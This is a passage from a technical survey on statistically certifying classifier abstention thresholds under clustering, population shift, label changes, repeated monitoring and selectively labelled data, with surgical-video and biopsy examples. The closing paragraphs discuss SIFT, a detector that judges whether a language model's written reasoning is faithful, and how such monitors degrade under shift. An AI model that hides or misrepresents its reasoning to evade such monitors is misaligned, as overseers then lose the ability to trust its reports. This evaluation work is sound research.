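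Separate calibration doesn't make the videos independent. Videos from the same centre share surgeons, equipment and types of patients, so if the system makes a mistake on one, it is more likely to make a mistake on the others. The design effect introduced earlier for repeated votes applies here too. Suppose the 135 disputed training videos came from 27 centres, five from each, and errors within a centre had a correlation of 0.2. The design effect would be $1+4\times0.2=1.8$, so the 135 videos would give about as much information as 75 independent ones.

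The binomial test does not account for this clustering, so it still allows 8 false confirmations. If the true rate were just over 10%, the chance of 8 or fewer would be about 7% with independent videos, which is within the permitted 10%, but roughly 14% with the clustering in this example. Adding videos from new centres would help more than adding videos from the same ones.

The videos also share raters. Twenty experts provided about 3,000 ratings, or 150 each on average, so one lenient expert could turn many clear videos into disputed ones. Adding more videos rated by the same twenty would not show how other experts would rate them.

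Finally, the label shift means the training and test videos came from different populations. For all these reasons, Xiang and colleagues checked the guarantee empirically. When they resampled whole countries in the test set, the interval for the temporal scorer's false-confirmation rate on disputed videos was 0–15.2% under the certified rule and 15.8–45.2% under standard calibration. The certified rule did much better, but its interval includes rates above the 10% limit.

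### Vendors and countries left out of calibration

Xiang and colleagues also ran a test much like Zhou and Wang's on their development data. For each of the 21 camera vendors and countries with at least one disputed video, they removed that group from the calibration set, recalculated the threshold, and applied it to the group's disputed videos. Most disputed videos count twice in the results, once for their country and once for their vendor, so the 135 videos give 238 entries.

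| Calibration rule | Frame scorer, wrongly confirmed | Temporal scorer, wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49 of 238 (21%) | 51 of 238 (21%) |
| Every group's rate, on average | 23 of 238 (10%) | 17 of 238 (7%) |
| Certified | 12 of 238 (5%) | 10 of 238 (4%) |

The certified rule's error rates were almost the same as when every group took part in calibration. In the six largest groups, which the full certificate covers by name, the rule wrongly confirmed 2 of 145 entries with the frame scorer and 5 with the temporal scorer. Standard calibration wrongly confirmed 26 and 27, respectively. For one vendor, standard calibration wrongly confirmed 12 of 32 disputed videos with the temporal scorer.

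These results are much better than Zhou and Wang's, probably for two reasons that may not hold at another hospital. The certified rule keeps the disputed rate at about half its limit, which leaves a margin like the one in *CARE*. The surgical groups also seem fairly similar to one another, whereas Zhou and Wang made their simulated groups very different.

The pooled figures could also hide a high error rate in one group. The 21 groups have about 11 disputed entries each on average. If the system made no errors on 11 independent videos, its true error rate could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Xiang and colleagues don't give an interval for the pooled rate because the entries aren't independent. They also limit the guarantee to the population of vendors and countries represented in their data.

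Leaving a group out of calibration is also an easier test than moving to a new hospital. The researchers removed the group's videos only from the data used to set the threshold. They had balanced the five training parts by country, so the scorer had usually been trained on other videos from the same country. At a hospital in a new country with a new vendor's camera, the images would be unfamiliar to the scorer as well.

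## Can a threshold be certified for a new population?

Developers can sometimes certify a threshold for a new population without collecting labels there. They must know how the mix of inputs has changed and assume that experts would label any given input as before. Researchers call the population that supplied the labelled calibration cases the source and the new population the target.

### Importance weighting

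The standard method counts each calibration case in proportion to how much more common its kind of input is in the target. The importance weight of an input $x$ is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the input's probabilities (or densities) in the source and the target. Suppose one camera model recorded 20% of the source videos but records 60% of the target videos. Its videos have a weight of 3, and all other videos have a weight of 40/80, or 0.5. With $g=1$ when the system answers and $\ell=1$ when it is wrong, the selective risk in the target is a ratio of two weighted means over the source:

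$$R_T=\frac{E_S[w\,g\,\ell]}{E_S[w\,g]}.$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 source videos come from that camera. The system answers 100 of those 200 and gets 10 wrong, and it answers 600 of the other 800 and gets 12 wrong. Its selective risk in the source is 22/700, or 3.1%. In the target, where videos from that camera have weight 3 and the others have weight 0.5, its selective risk is $(3\times10+0.5\times12)/(3\times100+0.5\times600)=36/600$, or 6%.

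The formula assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequencies of inputs change but the label distribution for each input stays the same. It also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source. Images from a camera that no source hospital used would have infinite weight.

### When only a limit on the weights is known

Suppose the developers don't know the weights but are confident that none exceeds $B$. The denominator of the formula is the target coverage $C_T$. Replacing $w$ by $B$ in the numerator gives

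$$R_T\le\frac{B\,E_S[g\,\ell]}{C_T}=\frac{B\,R_S\,C_S}{C_T},$$

where $R_S$ and $C_S$ are the selective risk and coverage in the source. If the system answers 60% of source cases with a risk of 2%, it answers 1.2% of all source cases wrongly. With $B=3$, it answers at most 3.6% of all target cases wrongly. If it answers half of the target cases, its selective risk there is at most 7.2%.

These figures are population values, so a certificate needs an upper bound on the 1.2% and a lower bound on the target coverage. The coverage bound requires no labels, because coverage depends only on whether the system answers. With 12 wrong answers in 1,000 source cases, 500 answers in 1,000 target cases and a 5% failure probability for each bound, the upper bound is about 1.9% and the lower bound is about 47%. The certified limit on the target risk is then about 12%.

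The bound also assumes the worst case about where the errors fall. In the camera example, it gives 11%, compared with 6% from the exact weights, because it treats every error as coming from the camera that becomes three times as common.

### Certificates with known weights

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in 2019. It counts each case $w(x)$ times instead of once, including the new one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applies the same weights to the rule for expected losses described earlier, for example with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. For a new input $x$, the rule picks the lowest threshold $\theta$ for which

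$$\frac{\sum_i w(X_i)\,L_i(\theta)+w(x)}{\sum_i w(X_i)+w(x)}\le\alpha .$$

If the calibration weights add up to 300 and the limit is 10%, a new case with a weight of 2 uses less than one percentage point of the limit. A case with a weight above 33 uses all of it, so the system has to abstain.

This guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) derive high-probability bounds on the coverage of prediction sets built from a particular dataset.

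Rejection sampling is the simplest way to get a high-probability certificate of selective risk. The developers keep each calibration case with probability $w(x)/B$. The kept cases have the same distribution as cases from the target, so the exact binomial bound applies. However, with $B=3$ the developers discard two thirds of their labels on average. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps all the cases and weights their losses inside Learn then Test. This method was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling in tests on simulated fraud detection and on image classification.

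For selective risk, developers can turn the weighted ratio into a single mean, much as Angelopoulos did without weights. The target risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E_S[w\,g\,(\ell-\alpha)]\le0.$$

At a 10% limit, a wrong answer contributes $0.9w$, a correct answer contributes $-0.1w$, and an abstention contributes zero. The developers certify the threshold if an upper confidence bound on the mean of these contributions is at most zero.

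Uneven weights make the data less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 500 for the 1,000 videos in the camera example. Aldirawi and colleagues use the same weights to extend their bounds for non-monotone losses, and they too note that large weights may require more calibration data.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses a different method, called SCoRE. It adapts the e-values described earlier, giving each new case an $E\ge0$ such that $\ell E$ has expected value at most 1. If the system answers only when $E\ge1/\alpha$, then $g\le\alpha E$, so the expected loss from its answers is at most $\alpha$. A second version controls the average loss per answered case in a batch. Both versions extend to covariate shift.

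The batch guarantee is weaker than an $(\alpha,\delta)$ certificate because it limits only the expected risk and counts a batch with no answers as having zero risk. If the system gives any answers in only half of the batches, an average risk of 5% across all batches allows an average of 10% in that half. Bai and Jin note that the difference from ordinary selective risk disappears as the batches grow.

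### Estimated weights

Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of coming from the target, the estimated weight is 75/25, or 3.

Errors in the weights bias the estimated risk, and more labels from the source don't remove the bias. If the developers in the camera example estimated the weights as 2 and 0.75 instead of 3 and 0.5, they would compute a target risk of 4.5% instead of 6%. *Conformal Risk Control* leaves a full study of estimated weights to future work, and Aldirawi and colleagues say that a finite-sample guarantee would need further control of the estimation error.

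Images make the problem harder because they have so many dimensions. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, avoid estimating the weights directly. Their prediction sets reach the desired set coverage in the target population up to a small error term, but this guarantee does not extend to selective risk.

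### Requiring a minimum coverage

All of these methods can meet a risk limit by answering almost no cases. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who also needs the system to answer at least a share $\beta$ of the target cases. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with probability at least $1-\delta$, or refuses. They study how much data this joint certificate needs when the population changes, and do not claim that the certificate itself is new.

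Some combinations of risk limit and minimum coverage are impossible to meet, however much data the operator has. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 18% of the easier half of target inputs and 28% of the harder half, and the risk limit is 20%. It can answer the whole easier half and then add harder inputs until its average error reaches 20%, at 62.5% coverage. Liu and colleagues call this highest possible coverage the frontier. This classifier therefore cannot meet a 65% minimum.

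Below the frontier, the cost depends on the slack $s$, the distance between the frontier and the required coverage. It also depends on $\kappa$, the amount by which the error probability of the inputs just inside the frontier exceeds the limit. In the example, $\kappa$ is 8 percentage points. With known weights, the required numbers of labelled source cases $n$ and unlabelled target cases $m$ are roughly

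$$n\approx\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2},\qquad m\approx\frac{\beta}{s^2}.$$

The risk test uses the source labels, and the coverage test uses the target inputs. For a minimum coverage of 60%, the slack is 2.5 points, and the formulas give 150,000 labelled and 960 unlabelled cases. For a minimum of 55%, they give about 15,000 and 100. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and the effect of $B$, so they indicate relative sample sizes, not how many cases to collect. For limits between 20% and 90% and minimum coverages up to 60%, Liu and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can do fundamentally better in the worst case without the weights.

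Only the weights of the cases the system answers seem to affect how many labels are needed. In one family of simulations, the number of labels needed by the version with estimated weights had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the unevenness of those weights, and 0.03 with the effective sample size over all cases. A second family gave much less clear results.

### Why a limit on the weights isn't enough

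If the operator knows only that no weight exceeds $B$, some populations that comfortably meet the risk limit and the minimum coverage cannot be reliably certified by any valid procedure, however large the sample. Liu and colleagues prove this for a 50% risk limit, a 50% minimum coverage and any $B$ of at least 2.

Their construction divides part of the input space into many tiny pairs of cells, equally common in the source. In each pair, the classifier is wrong on, say, 75% of cases in one cell (the risky one) and 25% in the other (the safe one). One cell has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5. If the risky cells have the larger weight, the classifier's error rate on the pairs in the target is 62.5%, and no threshold meets both requirements. If the safe cells have the larger weight, its error rate is 37.5%, and the highest possible coverage is 75%.

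Source labels show which cell of a pair is risky, and target inputs show which is more common. Telling the two situations apart requires both kinds of evidence about the same pair. For any sample size, there can be so many pairs that the samples almost never contain both for any one pair, and the data then look nearly the same in both situations. A procedure that certified the good population more than half the time would therefore also certify the bad one more than a quarter of the time, which exceeds the permitted $\delta$ of at most 12.5%.

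The simple bound with $B=3$ is still valid, and it can certify a classifier whose source risk is low enough. But it can't certify every population in which a suitable threshold exists, and the theorem shows that no refinement of the bound could.

Liu and colleagues restore the possibility with a stronger assumption. Before seeing any data, the developers divide the inputs into $K$ cells and assume that the weight is constant within each. Camera model and country could define such cells, further divided by confidence score. The procedure then works as follows:

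1. Split the source cases and the target inputs into two parts each.
2. Use the first parts to estimate each cell's weight, as its share of the target divided by its share of the source.
3. Use the other source part to test the risk at each threshold, with an extra margin for errors in the weights.
4. Use the other target part to compute a lower bound on coverage.
5. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, return the one with the highest coverage bound. If none passes, refuse and report which test failed.

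### The audit and the refusal

Liu and colleagues checked the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each and $\delta=5\%$. A certificate was false if the true risk was above its limit or the true coverage was below the minimum.

| Method | Settings certified | False certificates | Settings with a significant excess of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
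| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk test with no coverage requirement | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |

The risk test and weighted conformal prediction don't guarantee a minimum coverage, so their failures are consistent with the guarantees they do provide. The failures show what can happen if an operator relies on these methods to ensure a minimum coverage. Treating estimates as exact gave a false certificate in about 18% of all runs.

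When the weights are estimated, the procedure avoids false certificates mostly by refusing to certify. In one setting, the procedure with known weights certified in every run once it had 16,384 cases, while the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The two procedures also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights accounts for at most a 64-fold increase in the number of cases needed. Finer divisions also require more cases. With about a million cases, the procedure certified in every run with 4 cells, in 72% of runs with 8 and in none with 16.

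The guarantee can also fail if the weights vary with the errors inside a cell. When Liu and colleagues set up this situation, the procedure issued false certificates, and its output showed no sign of the problem.

The next test used real questions and two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The source was SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the target was NewsQA, which asks about news articles. A 10% risk limit and a 60% minimum coverage were set in advance. For both models, the procedure certified no threshold in any of the 1,000 resamples because the risk test failed.

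Refusing appears to have been correct, judging by the target labels, which the procedure hadn't used. At a 10% risk, the highest possible coverage was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even at a 20% risk, DeepSeek reached only 52.5%. More data would therefore not have helped, and the operator would have needed a better model or a weaker requirement. When the researchers treated their estimates as exact, they certified Llama in 99.9% of resamples, although its actual risk was 27.8%. But a procedure that always refused would have done equally well on this test, so the test doesn't show how often the method can certify a real system that meets the requirement.

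### A change in how experts label

Unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change of experts. If a stricter panel took over, every certificate described so far in this section would remain in place while the error rate rose.

Some methods assume a limit on how much labelling changes, rather than assuming that it stays the same. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) builds prediction intervals that remain valid if the label distribution for given inputs moves by no more than a stated distance. Similarly, if the chance that a panel rejects the system's answer rises by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input, the selective risk rises by at most $\varepsilon$. In the previous section's example of a stricter pool, the chance of rejection rose by 25 percentage points for an answer with 80% support, which is far more than a 10% limit on selective risk allows. The unlabelled data can't be used to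 estimate $\varepsilon$, and the best source is a set of cases that the new experts have labelled.

### Labelling a small sample in the new population

If a hospital can have its own experts label a random sample of its cases, it can drop the assumptions about weights and labelling. The sample is a new calibration set that reflects the hospital's patients, cameras and experts, so the certificates for a single population apply to it.

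The simplest use of the sample is to test the old threshold. Because the developers chose that threshold on other data, the hospital needs only one test and no correction for searching over thresholds. If the system makes 4 errors in 100 answered cases, the exact upper bound on the error rate among answered cases is 7.8% with $\delta=0.1$.

If the old threshold fails, the hospital can search for another one on the new sample, with the usual statistical penalty for testing several candidates. It can also use the old labels and its unlabelled inputs to pick one stricter candidate before any new labels arrive, then use all of $\delta$ to test it. The result is valid even if the weights are badly wrong, because the test relies only on the new labels, but a poor choice of candidate reduces coverage. The old data can play the same role in transfer-informed betting, where they set the gambler's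 opening assumptions.

Certifying disputed cases takes many more labels. In the surgical test set, 39 of 300 videos (13%) were disputed negatives. A hospital with a similar mix would need about 170 videos to expect 22 disputed negatives, the minimum for a certificate at 10%. With three ratings per video, that is about 510 ratings. Even then, a single false confirmation among the 22 would prevent the certificate.

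### Checking the system repeatedly

A certificate from one sample describes the population at that time. If a hospital computes a new 90% bound from fresh cases every month, the chance that at least one of twelve independent bounds is too low can reach 72%. To keep that chance within $\delta$, a hospital planning twelve checks can use $\delta/12$ for each, which raises the minimum number of error-free answers for a 10% limit from 22 to 46. If the hospital doesn't know how many checks it will make, it can use $\delta/(t(t+1))$ for check $t$, because these amounts never add up to more than $\delta$. The twelfth check then needs 70 error-free answers.

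*Drift-to-Action Controllers* turns the running bound mentioned earlier into a rule for operating a system. At time $t$, the upper bound on the average loss in a window of recent cases is

$$U_t=\hat R_t+\text{margin}(n_t,\delta),$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the average loss on the $n_t$ randomly drawn cases with labels. While $U_t$ stays below the limit, the system runs normally. Once $U_t$ exceeds it, the system abstains or hands cases to people, and the operator may retrain it or return to an earlier version. Changes in the inputs or in the model's uncertainty can prompt the controller to request more labels, but they never count as proof of safety.

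In tests on tissue images, pictures in different visual styles and simulated data, the controller had almost no safety violations, with a moderate trade-off. However, the bound applies to the average loss on recent cases, not upcoming ones, so the controller can't detect a sudden change until the affected cases enter the window and their labels arrive. To bound selective risk instead of the average loss over all cases, the operator should sample only from the cases the classifier answered.

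*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses the related problem of recalibrating as labelled cases accumulate, with a guarantee that holds simultaneously for every calibration set size. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the betting approach to raise an alarm when the risk exceeds its limit. They control the rate of false alarms and assume little about the shift. The absence of an alarm doesn't certify that the risk is within its limit, because the evidence of a violation may still be too weak to trigger one.

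A system can also cause the shift, for example if its past answers affect which cases doctors send to it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses weights to handle this kind of feedback, but only where developers can quantify the shift.

### When only some cases have labels

Hospitals often have labels only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this problem with covariate shift. They have a source dataset with labels for some cases and a target dataset with none. If $D=1$ for labelled cases and $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a source case with input $x$ has a label, the average loss in the target is

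$$E_S\left[w(X)\,\frac{D}{\pi(X)}\,\ell\right].$$

Dividing by $\pi$ makes each labelled case also count for similar unlabelled cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions look suspicious and 900 look harmless, and doctors biopsy 80 of the suspicious ones and 90 of the others. The classifier is wrong on 4 of the 80 and 18 of the 90, so the raw error rate is 22/170, or 12.9%. Dividing by $\pi$ counts each biopsied suspicious lesion 1.25 times and each biopsied harmless-looking one 10 times, which gives an estimated error rate of $(5+180)/1000$, or 18.5%. If half of the lesions in the target population look suspicious, the importance weights change the estimate to 12.5%.

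The correction requires that doctors' choices depend only on recorded information. If they biopsy a harmless-looking lesion because the patient says it has been growing, and nobody records this, the estimate may be wrong. Every kind of source case must also have some chance of being labeled. Ulichney and Coston point out that no one can directly test the first requirement or covariate shift with the observed data. In experiments with intensive-care records, their method estimated the target risk more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

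Developers who choose which cases the experts label can avoid part of this difficulty. They can label difficult cases more often, as long as they choose at random and record each case's probability of being chosen. The values of $\pi$ are then exact, and the betting bound can use the reweighted losses, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Finite-sample and asymptotic guarantees

Ulichney and Coston's estimator has an asymptotic guarantee, meaning its errors approach a normal distribution as the dataset grows. A finite-sample certificate holds at the dataset size the developers have. The difference is largest when errors are rare and calibration sets are small.

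Suppose the true selective risk is just over 5%, and the developers test a 5% limit on 50 answered cases with $\delta=0.1$. The usual normal approximation gives an upper bound below 5% if they see at most one error, which happens 28% of the time. The exact bound is below 5% only if they see no errors, which happens 7.7% of the time. With 1,000 answered cases, using the approximation leads to a false certificate about 11% of the time, close to the permitted 10%.

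In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) present a system that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. They describe its certificate as asymptotic, so it doesn't by itself guarantee the stated failure rate for any particular calibration set. They also tested such detectors on new subjects, languages and models, and every existing detector lost at least 0.15 in AUROC on some of these changes. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, no better than chance, in a new language, so moving its threshold could not have separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

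SIFT abstained on 51% of cases to maintain its guarantee. At equal coverage, the difference in robustness between SIFT and a simple ensemble of detectors was not statistically significant ($p=0.21$). More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, not from the change of population, so averaging several runs removed most of it and used fewer resources than training for robustness to shift.
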